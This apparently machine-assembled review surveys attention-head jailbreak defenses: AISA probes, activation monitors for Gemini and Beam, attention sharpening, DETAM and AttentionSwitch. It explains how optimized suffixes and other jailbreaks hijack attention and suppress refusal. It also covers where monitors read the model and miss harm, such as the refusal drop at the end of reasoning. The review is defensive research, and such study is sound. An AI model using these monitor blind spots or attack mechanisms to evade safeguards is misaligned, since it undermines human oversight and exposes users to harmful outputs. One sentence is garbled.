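The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training on labeled prompts. The result lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful. Training can pick any direction in the head's output that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, even a direction unrelated to refusal. A safety head in AISA is therefore one whose output predicts whether a prompt is harmful, and disabling it might not change what the model refuses.

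Song and colleagues then rank all heads by their probes' accuracy on a separate validation set, keep the top 16 (the set $\mathcal{S}$), and average:

$$q=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{(l,i)\in\mathcal{S}}p_i^{(l)}.$$

The 16 probes each have 128 weights and one offset, for a total of 2,064 parameters, or about 4 kilobytes. Adding more heads raised accuracy quickly at first and then lowered it, more so in uncensored models than in instruction-tuned ones. Most of the selected heads are in the middle layers. The selection moved toward later layers only in strongly safety-trained models.

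A plain average is more vulnerable to suppressed heads than the rule of Yin and colleagues, which uses only the highest scores. Suppose all 16 probes give 0.95 on a harmful request, and a jailbreak then lowers four of those scores to 0.05. The average falls to 0.725. The drop is moderate because a probability cannot go below zero, so no single head can lower the average by more than one sixteenth.

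Song and colleagues also compared the probes' learned weights across four versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard instruct model, the uncensored one, one with extra safety training, and a "dark" one that its maker had fine-tuned on illicit material. Two random vectors with 128 entries rarely have a cosine similarity above $3/\sqrt{128}\approx 0.265$, but the weights of many probes were more similar than this across versions. The researchers conclude that awareness of harm comes from pretraining and persists through any later fine-tuning.

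Zhao and colleagues provide separate support for the claim of persistence. They found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal harm signal. The claim about pretraining is weaker because none of the four versions is the plain pretrained model. The comparison shows that related models represent the same feature of the training prompts, but that feature could be jailbreak style.

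### Detection scores and the role of the training data

Song and colleagues trained the probes on about 8,400 prompts in ALL-4, a collection they assembled from four parts: nine kinds of jailbreak mixed with ordinary instructions, forbidden questions mixed with harmless prompts that sound sensitive, a balanced sample of the large WildJailbreak dataset, and a community-made jailbreak set. They tested the risk score as a detector on 13 datasets. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a mean accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.920 for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Probes on Llama-2-13B reached 0.9205, and those on GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest accuracy of the five models tested, at 0.890.

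Five of the 13 datasets are ALL-4 and its four parts, so the mean gives a lot of weight to prompts like those in training. On the other eight, the average is 0.931 for the Llama-3.1 probes and 0.940 for GPT-5-mini. The probes still come close to GPT-5-mini, though they add only 2,064 parameters to a model that has to run anyway.

The Llama-3.1 probes did worst on AEGIS-2, where they scored 0.722 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.799. On the mixture of forbidden and sensitive-sounding questions, the probes scored 0.789 even though they were trained on prompts of the same kind, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.756. On WildJailbreak, the probes scored 0.873 and GPT-5-mini 0.933. The WildJailbreak test set has roughly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one, so accuracy on it depends little on how the probes treat harmless requests in jailbreak wording. Three of the eight unseen datasets contain only harmful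 prompts, so a detector that flags everything would score perfectly on them. Song and colleagues also left optimized suffixes out of their own attack set, reasoning that they take a lot of computation to produce and are easy to neutralize by other means.

They attribute half of AISA's success to their training data. Every trainable method they compared did better after training on ALL-4 than on AEGIS-2, which has more than twice as many prompts.

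Work on badly trained probes suggests why the training data matter so much. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer state to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, a Llama-3.1-8B classifier caught only 7.5% after training on one dataset and 29% after training on another.

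Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content in prompts with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these prompts, but rephrasing the harmless versions largely fixed the errors. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple word-counting method did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, so results on those datasets could not show whether a probe had learned more than phrasing.

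ALL-4 includes sensitive-sounding questions and ordinary requests in jailbreak wording, two kinds of harmless examples that Wang and colleagues' training sets lacked. The Llama-3.1 probes in AISA caught 98.5% of HarmBench. The probes in the two studies also read different parts of the model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. But better data improved the other detectors too, so the choice of examples probably contributed more to the result than the choice of heads.

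### From a score to a different reply

AISA uses the risk score $q$ to adjust the model's logits, the raw token scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. If $q$ is at most 0.4, nothing changes. If it is 0.85 or higher, AISA forces a prewritten refusal by raising the logits of its tokens and of the token that ends the reply. In between, it shifts the model's logits $\ell$ toward a refusal vector $c$:

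$$\tilde{\ell}=\ell+\lambda(q)\,(c-\ell)=\big(1-\lambda(q)\big)\,\ell+\lambda(q)\,c,$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the risk. Song and colleagues argue that this amplifies something already present. On a harmful prompt, even an uncensored model gives refusal words more probability than usual, though often too little for them to win.

Suppose ten of the 16 probes give 0.9 and six give 0.1, so that $q$ is 0.6. Song and colleagues use a linear boost but don't state its exact form, so assume that $\lambda$ rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at 0.85. Then

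$$\lambda(0.6)=\frac{0.6-0.4}{0.85-0.4}\approx 0.44.$$

Say the model is choosing between "Sure", with a logit of 5, and "Sorry", with a logit of 3. Without steering, it picks "Sorry" 12% of the time. If the refusal vector has 0 for "Sure" and 8 for "Sorry", the adjusted logits are about 2.8 and 5.2, and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 92%. Song and colleagues also tried a quadratic boost, $4(q-0.4)^2$, but rejected it as too weak. At this score the boost is 0.16, which would raise the probability of "Sorry" to 40% in the same example.

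To measure the effect, they rated replies to harmful prompts on a five-point scale from StrongReject, where 1 is safest. The table shows average scores for three models with little or no safety training. The last column gives the score of each model's standard instruct version without AISA.

| Model | AdvBench, no defense | AdvBench, AISA | ALL-4, no defense | ALL-4, AISA | ALL-4, instruct version |
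|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 3.47 | 1.01 | 2.66 | 1.54 | 2.45 |
| Llama-2-7B, uncensored | 2.75 | 1.11 | 2.51 | 1.99 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "dark" | 2.07 | 1.03 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.84 |

(Song and colleagues report the same AISA scores for the uncensored Llama-3.1-8B elsewhere, so it's unclear which of the two models the last row describes.)

AISA brought all three models close to the safest possible score on AdvBench, which consists of plain harmful requests, the easiest kind to recognize. On ALL-4, which contains many jailbreaks, the improvement was smaller even though the probes had trained on similar prompts. AISA still did better there than standard instruction tuning for Mistral and Llama-3.1. For Llama-2, Meta's own training worked far better than applying AISA to an uncensored model.

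The middle band leads to fewer refusals of harmless prompts, but it did not make replies safer than a simple cutoff would have. On the uncensored Llama-3.1-8B, refusing everything above 0.5 scored 1.43 on ALL-4, compared with 1.59 for the two-threshold version.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, handle uncertain scores differently. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. Prompts with low scores pass, prompts with high scores trigger the safeguard, and a second language model judges those in between. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The second model adds information about whether an ambiguous prompt is harmful, whereas AISA's blended logits can only produce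 a compromise between answering and refusing. However, AISA never has to run another model.

### Head probes in models that accept images

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied a similar idea to models that take both images and text. When they trained a probe on each head with plenty of data, more than half of the heads could separate harmful from harmless prompts with over 80% accuracy. So they trained the probes on very little data, sometimes a single harmful and harmless pair, and selected the small group of heads that still passed 80%. A single logistic classifier then uses the outputs of all the selected heads. When it flags a prompt, the system adds a warning to the prompt and lets the model answer, instead of refusing outright.

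On MM-SafetyBench, where most of the harmful content is in the image, this cut the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.21% to 3.57%, as judged by keywords. The share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 94.94% to 90.03%. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench was 88.6% accurate on another benchmark, VLGuard, about ten points below a detector trained on VLGuard.

MM-SafetyBench is a weak test of whether the heads are needed. A classifier that read only the image encoder was 94.04% accurate, compared with 95.38% for the selected heads. Recognizing the look of the attack images may have been enough. On VLGuard, which puts harmful content in both text and images, the encoder classifier dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, while the heads reached 98.42%. This is much better evidence that the language model's heads combine text and image information into a usable signal.

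Zheng and colleagues also compared two ways of reading the head outputs. On MM-SafetyBench, reading them at the last token of the prompt gave the 95.38%, while averaging them over all tokens gave only 67.11%. The gap was smaller on VLGuard, with 98.42% for the last token and 90.35% for the average.

### Which token to read

AISA also reads the last token of the prompt, one of the fixed structural tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's reply. Song and colleagues chose it after following the probes' predictions through whole prompts. On harmful prompts, the predictions from the 16 heads differed to varying degrees while the model processed the request, then converged sharply over the last few structural tokens. They did not converge this way on harmless prompts.

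Other findings suggest that the position AISA reads is risky, because attackers have good reason to target it. Zhao and colleagues located the refusal signal there, which jailbreaks suppress. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the same stretch of structural tokens in six chat models. On harmful requests, many heads shifted attention from the user's words to these tokens. Replacing the activations at these tokens with ones from a harmless prompt increased compliance more than replacing those at the request itself. Common jailbreaks also disturbed the harm signal at these tokens.

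AISA's detection scores suggest that enough information about harm remains there anyway. Its probes are trained on jailbreaks labeled as harmful, so they can use whatever traces an attack leaves, even when the refusal signal is low. How well they detect an unfamiliar attack depends on whether it leaves similar traces.

Reasoning models complicate the choice because they write a long chain of thought before answering and close it with a fixed marker. Structural tokens therefore appear both at the end of the prompt and just before the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the last layer to predict whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score climbed, settled at a level comparable to well-aligned models', and dropped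 abruptly at the closing marker, after which the models tended to comply. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the thinking short reduced the drop and made refusals more common.

Well-aligned models such as Phi-4 and Qwen3 showed little or no drop, and in some cases their scores rose at the end. The probe was trained on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations, so the high scores during the thinking may partly reflect harmful subject matter, which a model naturally discusses while it reasons about a harmful request.

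Suppose the refusal score is 0.9 for the first 395 tokens of thinking and 0.2 for the last five. A monitor that reads only the token before the answer gets 0.2 and lets the request through, while one that takes the highest score gets 0.9. Moving AISA's probes to the end of the thinking could therefore make them miss requests that the model had earlier recognized as harmful. Reading at the end of the prompt avoids the drop but misses anything the model works out later, such as the meaning of an encoded request.

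Song and colleagues tested AISA on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and found a mean accuracy of 0.913. But Qwen3 is one of the models whose refusal score drops little or not at all at the closing marker, so this is weak evidence about models with a larger drop. It is also unclear whether the score of a probe trained to detect harm would fall there too.

A monitor can score every token instead of a single position, but it then has to combine the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers options including the mean, the maximum, weighted averages, and the highest average over a sliding window. Taking the maximum avoids the dilution that made averaging fail in Hu and colleagues' detector, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold by accident, a monitor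 using the maximum would wrongly flag about 1% of prompts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 100,000.

Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem when probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Probes that used a weighted average over the whole prompt raised too many false alarms. Probes that used the highest token score, or the highest average over ten tokens, worked better on long prompts.

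Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, gave their probe a memory that it updates at every token. The probe monitors Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, across the prompt, reasoning, replies and tool calls. The researchers trained it on over a million labeled chunks of long agent transcripts. A chunk can include a harmful action and the reasoning that leads to it, so the probe learns to flag harm before the action. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, and Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, caught 72.7%.

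The Gemini and Beam probes both read the residual stream, so their success supports trained probes in general more than it supports selecting a few heads. Alfano and colleagues also found that with 10,000 training chunks, the Beam probe, which has memory, performed about as well as a simpler probe that looked at each token separately. It performed better only with more data. AISA's training set is close to that size, with about 8,400 prompts.

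## The case for returning attention to the harmful request

AISA imposes a refusal from outside, without repairing whatever a jailbreak has done to the model's own refusal mechanism. Other defenses try to repair that mechanism. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, an optimized suffix drew the attention of eight key heads away from the harmful instruction. If jailbreaks work by causing this loss of attention, moving attention back to the request should restore the refusal.

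### How far attention falls during an attack

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the loss across whole models instead of a few chosen heads. They start from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its reply. If the request occupies tokens $n_1$ to $n_2$ of a prompt with $n$ tokens, its attention share in head $h$ of layer $l$ is

$$p^{h,l}=\sum_{i=n_1}^{n_2}\alpha_{n,i}^{(l,h)},$$

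where $\alpha_{n,i}$ is the share that the last token gives to token $i$. They compute this share for the request alone ($p_b$) and for the same request surrounded by attack text ($p_a$). The ratio is the attention rate:

$$\text{ar}^{h,l}=\frac{p_a^{h,l}}{p_b^{h,l}}.$$

A rate of 0.3 means the head gives the request 30% of the attention it gave before the attack. The rate doesn't show how much attention that was. Falls from 0.60 to 0.18 and from 0.010 to 0.003 both give a rate of 0.3, but the first seems far more likely to affect refusal.

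The main experiment used GCG, the standard search for optimized suffixes, on 100 harmful requests and four models. Each search ran for 2,000 steps with a 60-token suffix. In Gemma2-9B, the median attention rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. Any 60 extra tokens will take some attention from the request, which probably explains the initial 0.8. Because the suffix length was fixed, the further drop to 0.3 must come from which tokens the search chose. The rate also dropped significantly in Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

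Most other attacks don't leave such a clear record of how a prompt went from failure to success, so Hu, Chen and Ho worked backward from finished prompts. They replaced randomly chosen parts of the attack text with the placeholder "x", reducing the share replaced from all of the text to none. They did this for GCG, AutoDAN and many-example prompts, limiting the last to eight examples each because of memory constraints. The more of the attack text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the lower the attention rate fell.

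Two existing defenses show a similar pattern. SmoothLLM runs the model on many randomly garbled copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Token Highlighter finds the tokens that contribute most to compliance and shrinks their embeddings, the input vectors that represent them. Neither defense targets attention directly, but at stronger settings both raised the attention rate and lowered the attack success rate.

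This evidence shows that attention to the request and resistance to jailbreaks are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Masking a role-play prompt with "x" restores attention to the request, but it also deletes the role-play, and either change could bring back the refusal.

### Whether the lost attention makes the attack succeed

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) worked mainly with Gemma2-2B and 1,200 GCG suffixes. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they stopped particular later parts of the text from attending to the suffix and checked whether the attack still worked. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked this attention from the structural tokens at the end of the prompt, but only occasional ones failed when they blocked it from the tokens of the reply.

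A suffix could work only by getting the model to start with a word like "Sure", after which the rest of the reply might follow automatically. To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to start with agreement and blocked the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed.

They also tried the reverse, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request and copying the attention output at the structural tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The attention output at these few tokens is therefore necessary for these jailbreaks and usually sufficient.

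How much of that output comes from the request, and how much from the suffix? Attention shares give only a partial answer, because a head can attend to a token and write very little. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each group of tokens contributes to the layer's total attention output. Let $Y_{i\to j}^{(h)}$ be the vector that head $h$ writes at position $j$ on account of token $i$, and let $Y_j$ be the sum over all heads and tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens $\mathcal{T}$ is

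$$D_{\mathcal{T}}=\frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_h Y_{i\to j}^{(h)},\,Y_j\big\rangle}{\|Y_j\|^2}.$$

These values also sum to one over all tokens, but they account for the size and direction of what the heads write. In the upper half of the model, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, and the request's contribution almost disappeared. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was clearest.

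One of the comparison suffixes, a handwritten jailbreak that pressures the model to start its reply by agreeing, dominated the output far less than GCG did. The causal evidence covers only optimized suffixes, although Hu, Chen and Ho call the loss of attention universal and their masking test shows some loss in other attacks. Attacks written in ordinary language may depend less on this loss.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks*, used loss of attention to explain a difference between two jailbreaks, PAIR and ArtPrompt. At the last token of the instruction, the model represented successful PAIR prompts as mostly harmless, but it still represented successful ArtPrompt prompts, which disguise sensitive words as pictures made of typed characters, as harmful. Yi and colleagues attribute this difference to length,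 because PAIR makes the prompt longer and ArtPrompt, they say, does not. But PAIR also rewords the request, which could weaken the harm signal without any loss of attention. Their defense amplifies attention to the harmful tokens and then classifies the prompt by its harm signal, so it uses restored attention to improve a monitor.

The jailbreak templates that Yin and colleagues studied both reduce attention to the harmful request and add a signal against refusal in the suppressed heads. Returning attention to the request should reduce that signal too, because less attention would go to the template.

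### Sharpening the attention of every head

Hu, Chen and Ho's own defense, Attention Sharpening, changes the softmax. If $s_i$ is the attention score of prompt token $i$ in some head, the new attention share is

$$\alpha_i'=\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{n}\alpha_m\Big)\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(s_j/T)},\qquad T<1.$$

The first factor preserves the prompt's total share of attention, so the words that the model has already written in its reply keep theirs. Within the prompt, a temperature $T$ below 1 exaggerates the differences between scores. The ratio between any two tokens' shares becomes

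$$\frac{\alpha_i'}{\alpha_j'}=\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Sharpening the softmax shifts the balance of attention toward the harmful request only where the request already outscores the attack text. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. An ordinary softmax gives them shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Sharpening it by lowering the temperature to $T=0.4$ changes the shares to 0.92, 0.08 and 0.01. If the request has the score of 2, its share rises, as intended. If the attack text has the score of 2 and the request has the score of 1, the request's share falls by two thirds.

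Lowering the temperature does almost nothing when the added tokens and the request tokens have the same score. In the earlier example, with twenty added tokens and ten request tokens tied, the request was left with 32% of the attention. At $T=0.4$ it has 33%, because only the neutral tokens lose attention, and they had little to begin with.

Sharpening also applies the same temperature to every head in every layer, including the many that do ordinary work such as tracking grammar. It does not identify the safety heads or locate the request.

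Hu, Chen and Ho anticipate that attention could go to the wrong tokens. They argue that if it concentrates on the attack text, the model may lose track of the harmful request and give an irrelevant answer, so the attack fails without a refusal. This is plausible, and the classifier they used to judge replies would presumably count an irrelevant answer as safe. But the published results don't separate irrelevant answers from restored refusals. The difference matters for ordinary users, because the model could lose track of their requests too.

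Hu, Chen and Ho tested sharpening on prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-example attacks that had all succeeded against the undefended models. With sharpening, an average of 51% still worked, ranging from 28% in Gemma2-9B to 75% in Mistral-7B. The average was 48% with Token Highlighter and 29% with SmoothLLM. The researchers tuned both of these defenses to match sharpening's success rate as closely as possible, which partly explains the similar results for sharpening and Token Highlighter. SmoothLLM blocked many more attacks even at the weakest setting they tried.

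The main advantage of sharpening is that it needs no extra computation, whereas SmoothLLM runs the model 20 times per prompt and Token Highlighter has to compute gradients. SmoothLLM also degrades ordinary replies more. Lower temperatures block more attacks, including more of the suffixes optimized against the sharpened model, but they also produce worse answers. Still, about half of the known jailbreaks get through, a modest result for a method aimed directly at the supposed cause.

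Ben-Tov and colleagues tried nearly the opposite. Across every head and layer, they ranked the connections from the user's text to the structural tokens by attention and multiplied the output of the top 1% by 0.1. The procedure doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to a suffix. On 1,500 GCG prompts, it lowered attack success from 60% to 9% in Gemma2-2B, to 16% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 points.

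Sharpening strengthens the connections with the most attention, while this method weakens them. Both reduced the success of suffix attacks, though on different prompts and mostly different models. Weakening probably works because the strongest connections in a GCG prompt lead mainly to the suffix. In heads with that pattern, sharpening would move more attention to the suffix. Its success against GCG would have to come from heads where the request still gets the most attention, or from answers that drift off target. Neither paper tests this directly.

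The weakening happens after the softmax, so the attention taken from the suffix doesn't go to any other token, and the request gains influence only relative to what is left. The test also covered only GCG prompts, and a role-play story may not have a small set of dominant connections to cut.

### DETAM: finding the request and boosting it

If a defense could identify the tokens that make up the request, it could raise their share of attention in any head, whether or not they had the top score. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) describe a general tool that steers a model's attention toward the parts of a prompt that the user wants to emphasize. A jailbreaker won't mark the harmful part, so *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) uses a language model to find it.

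The researchers warn that model that a user may conceal their true intention, and ask it for the core goal in 20 tokens. They treat the prompt tokens that express this goal as the request and the rest as attack text. They added three worked examples when using Llama-2-7b-chat because it struggled with the task.

DETAM then changes attention only in selected heads. To choose them, Li and colleagues compare prompts where the model resisted a jailbreak with prompts where it did not. For each head they compute the average attention per request token, $A(P)$, and per attack token, $A(T)$, and combine them:

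$$S=\frac{A(P)-A(T)}{A(P)}.$$

A head's sensitivity is the average of $S$ over successful defenses minus its average over failed ones:

$$\Delta\bar S=\bar S(D_{\text{success}})-\bar S(D_{\text{unsuccess}}).$$

Suppose a head gives each request token 2% of its attention and each attack token 1% when the model refuses. Then $S$ is 0.5. If these figures are reversed when the model complies, $S$ is −1, and the sensitivity is 1.5. A high positive sensitivity marks a head that attends more to the request when the defense holds. $S$ can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If a head gives each request token 0.1% and each attack token 2%, $S$ is −19, so a few extreme prompts could decide a head's ranking.

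The preprint is inconsistent about which heads to keep. In its description of the method, the selected heads have a sensitivity below a negative threshold, but in the later analysis their sensitivity is above a positive one. Only the positive threshold fits the argument, because a head with negative sensitivity attends relatively more to the attack text when the model refuses.

The formula for the boost has a more serious problem. To hide later tokens, models add a mask to the attention scores, normally 0 for a visible token and a huge negative number for a hidden one. As printed, DETAM multiplies mask entries for the request by a factor $\beta$:

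$$M'(k,l)=\begin{cases}\beta\cdot M(k,l) & \text{if } x_k \text{ belongs to the request}\\ M(k,l) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5. Multiplying zero by 5 still gives zero, and a huge negative number still hides the token after it is multiplied, so this formula would not change the model's behavior. The large effects they report must come from code that does something else. In the text, they describe multiplying the attention weights of the request tokens by $\beta$ and then normalizing. The abstract of the conference version, published in July 2025, also describes reallocating attention to the user's core intention.

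If the request has a share $p$ before the boost, its intended share afterward is

$$p'=\frac{\beta p}{\beta p+(1-p)}.$$

Boosting the request's attention weights by a factor of 5 and renormalizing raises a share of 0.20 to $1.0/(1.0+0.8)$, or 0.56. A mask could do this by adding $\ln 5\approx 1.6$ to the scores of the request tokens. In the three-token example where the attack text has the top score, the boost raises the request's share from 0.24 to 0.62, while sharpening lowered it to 0.08. The boost has little effect when a head places almost no attention on the request, since a share of 0.01 rises only to 0.05.

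DETAM applies the boost only while the model generates its first five tokens, since refusals usually begin there. This limits how much the boost harms the rest of the reply, but the defense then depends on the model starting to refuse almost immediately.

Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the harmful request drops because being helpful, which favors taking in the whole prompt, conflicts with being safe, which favors focusing on the harmful part. To test this, they ran the same jailbreaks with the system prompts "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are a safe assistant". The five most sensitive heads gave the harmful request much less attention under the "helpful" prompt. This supports a link between attention and the priority the model has been given, though the word "safe" may also make a model more likely to attend to dangerous words.

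### Attack results and the need to find the right request

The main test used 100 harmful requests and five attacks. GCG, DSN and RS optimize a suffix, DeepInception nests the request inside layers of fiction, and ReNeLLM rewrites it and embeds it in another task. The table shows attack success judged by keywords.

| Attack | Llama-2-7b-chat, no defense | Llama-2-7b-chat, DETAM | Vicuna-13b, no defense | Vicuna-13b, DETAM |
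|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 14% | 0% | 72% | 5% |
| DSN | 18% | 2% | 72% | 7% |
| RS | 78% | 2% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepInception | 49% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 71% | 2% | 89% | 6% |
| Average | 46.0% | 1.2% | 81.8% | 4.0% |

These reductions are much larger than those from sharpening, and they extend to attacks written in ordinary language. With DETAM, the average success rates under a second judge, GPT-4o, were 0.8% for Llama-2 and 2.2% for Vicuna. This judge counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so it would have missed partly harmful answers.

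The next-best defense was SafeDecoding, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to push the first words of a reply toward safety. Its average attack success rate on Llama-2 was 1.8%, a difference from DETAM of three prompts in 500. On Vicuna it was 11.8%, so DETAM's advantage is clearer on Vicuna, which has had less safety training. DETAM also lowered the average success rate of three of the attacks from 63.3% to 2.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 25% to 1.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

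DETAM did less well on 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, which imitate the tactics of real users. Measured by keyword matching, attack success fell from 18.5% to 10% in Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 26.5% in Vicuna. With GPT-4o as the judge, 10.5% of the attacks on Vicuna still succeeded, slightly more than with two rival defenses. A realistic prompt may spread its harmful purpose over several sentences, which would make it harder to separate the request from the attack text.

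Li and colleagues also tested DETAM against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training or editing. In a poisoned Llama-2 model, DETAM cut the success rate of attacks using the trigger from 100% to 8%. The result fits the idea that a trigger works by capturing attention, since DETAM boosts attention to the request and so reduces attention to the trigger, which isn't part of the request.

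The choice of heads may matter less than the method implies. Heads selected in Llama-2 also worked in Llama-3, cutting the success rate of RS from 96% to 4%, while random heads cut it to 22%. Meta trained the two models separately, so there is no obvious reason for a head in one to correspond to the head with the same number in the other.

DETAM depends on finding the right request. If the locator picks part of the cover story instead, the boost multiplies attention to the attacker's own text and draws attention further away from the harmful request. The locator is itself a language model processing a deceptive prompt, so the same disguise can mislead it, and it can't mark a request it doesn't recognize, such as one in an unfamiliar code. Li and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the locating step. They note that doing it by prompting doubles inference time, and they suggest a small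 dedicated model or a single combined pass to reduce the overhead.

Much of DETAM's success could also come from a good locator. Once a system has extracted the hidden request, it could give the model that request alone and check for a refusal. Llama-2 refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests in its official format, so this check might stop most of the same attacks. DETAM would still have the advantage of answering harmless prompts with their full context, but without comparing it to this check, it's hard to tell how much the attention boost contributes.

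### Changing the heads' output directly

Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, change the outputs of attention heads rather than their attention. An earlier paper by the group in Japanese, *LLMのアテンションヘッドに着目したジェイルブレイク攻撃の分析と防御手法の提案* (2025), describes the procedure on Llama-2-7b-chat. In 20 successful GCG attacks, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the plain request, which the model had refused, and measured how far the probability of starting with "Sure" fell. About 93% of heads made almost no difference, but one in layer 4 lowered the probability by 0.695 from an average of 0.768. The defense takes three to five of the most influential heads and, for the first token of the reply only, blends each head's current output $a$ with its average output $\bar a^{r}$ on 20 refused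 prompts: $a'=(1-\lambda)a+\lambda\bar a^{r}$. With five heads and $\lambda=0.75$, the success rate of GCG fell from 45.0% to 0.6% and that of AutoDAN from 30.8% to 0.7%, judged by keywords in the first 32 tokens. Changing a single head had a much more specialized effect. The layer-4 head cut GCG's success rate to 11.3% but had no effect on AutoDAN's, while a head in layer 10 cut AutoDAN's to 3.1%. The later paper reports a drop in average attack success from 39.3% to 1.1%. The method does not need to locate the harmful request, but it adds the same refusal pattern to every prompt, including harmless ones.

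Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, make the change depend on the prompt. They multiply a head's whole output by a positive number, which makes it stronger or weaker without altering its direction. For a selected head at token $t$, the multiplier is

$$\alpha_t=\exp\left[\lambda\, g\!\left(\frac{\tilde q_t^{\,T}w}{\sqrt{d_h}}+b\right)\right].$$

Here $\tilde q_t$ is the head's query vector after normalization, $d_h$ is its length, $w$ and $b$ are learned for each head, $g$ is a nonlinear function and $\lambda$ controls the strength. A multiplier of 1 leaves the head unchanged. Because the query varies from token to token, the same head can have a stronger effect at one token than at another. AttentionSwitch makes these changes only while the model processes the prompt, and they affect the reply through the keys and values that the model stores.

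DETAM and Arai's method choose which heads to modify before modifying them. Obidov and colleagues learn which heads to modify and how to modify them at the same time, because the best heads to change may depend on the change. They give every head a selection score, add random noise to the scores during training to try different subsets, and finally keep the top 20%. The training examples pair harmful prompts with refusals in the model's own style, and harmless prompts with its normal answers. The model's weights stay fixed.

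With only 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples, five models went from rejecting an average of 71.2% of attacks to rejecting 96.6%. OpenChat-3.5, the weakest of them, went from 43.2% to 91.6%. Training covered three of the nine kinds of attack in the test. Five of the other six optimize strings of tokens, as GCG does, so PAIR was the only unseen attack that works very differently.

Adapting the scaling strength to the prompt contributed much more to the method's rejection rate than finding exactly the right heads. Giving each head one fixed multiplier for all prompts lowered the rate from 96.6% to 82.9%. Choosing the heads with a rival method's selection procedure lowered it only to 94.7%, and scaling every head lowered it to 92.3%. Changing only a handful of heads was not enough. Averaged over three sizes of training set, the rejection rate was 81.7% when 1% of the heads were changed and 98.1%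 when 20% were changed (about 205 heads in Llama-3.1-8B).

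## The case for spreading refusal across more heads

Like the other defenses so far, AttentionSwitch does not change the model's weights. If refusal depends on a few heads, an attack only has to disrupt those few, and a defense that reinforces them still depends on them. Retraining could instead train many heads to produce a refusal, so that the model could still refuse if an attack disrupted several of them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and proposes a training method based on it.

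### Measuring how concentrated refusal is

For each harmful prompt, Huang and colleagues take the output $O_h$ of every head at the last token, after projection into the residual stream, and measure how much of it lies along the refusal direction $r$:

$$s_h=\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\|r\|}.$$

The test sets the outputs of the $n$ highest-scoring heads to zero while the model replies, and Llama Guard 3 judges whether the reply is harmful. The score is an absolute value, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that pushes equally strongly for it. Removing a head that opposes refusal should make the model refuse more, so the test may overestimate how many heads refusal depends on.

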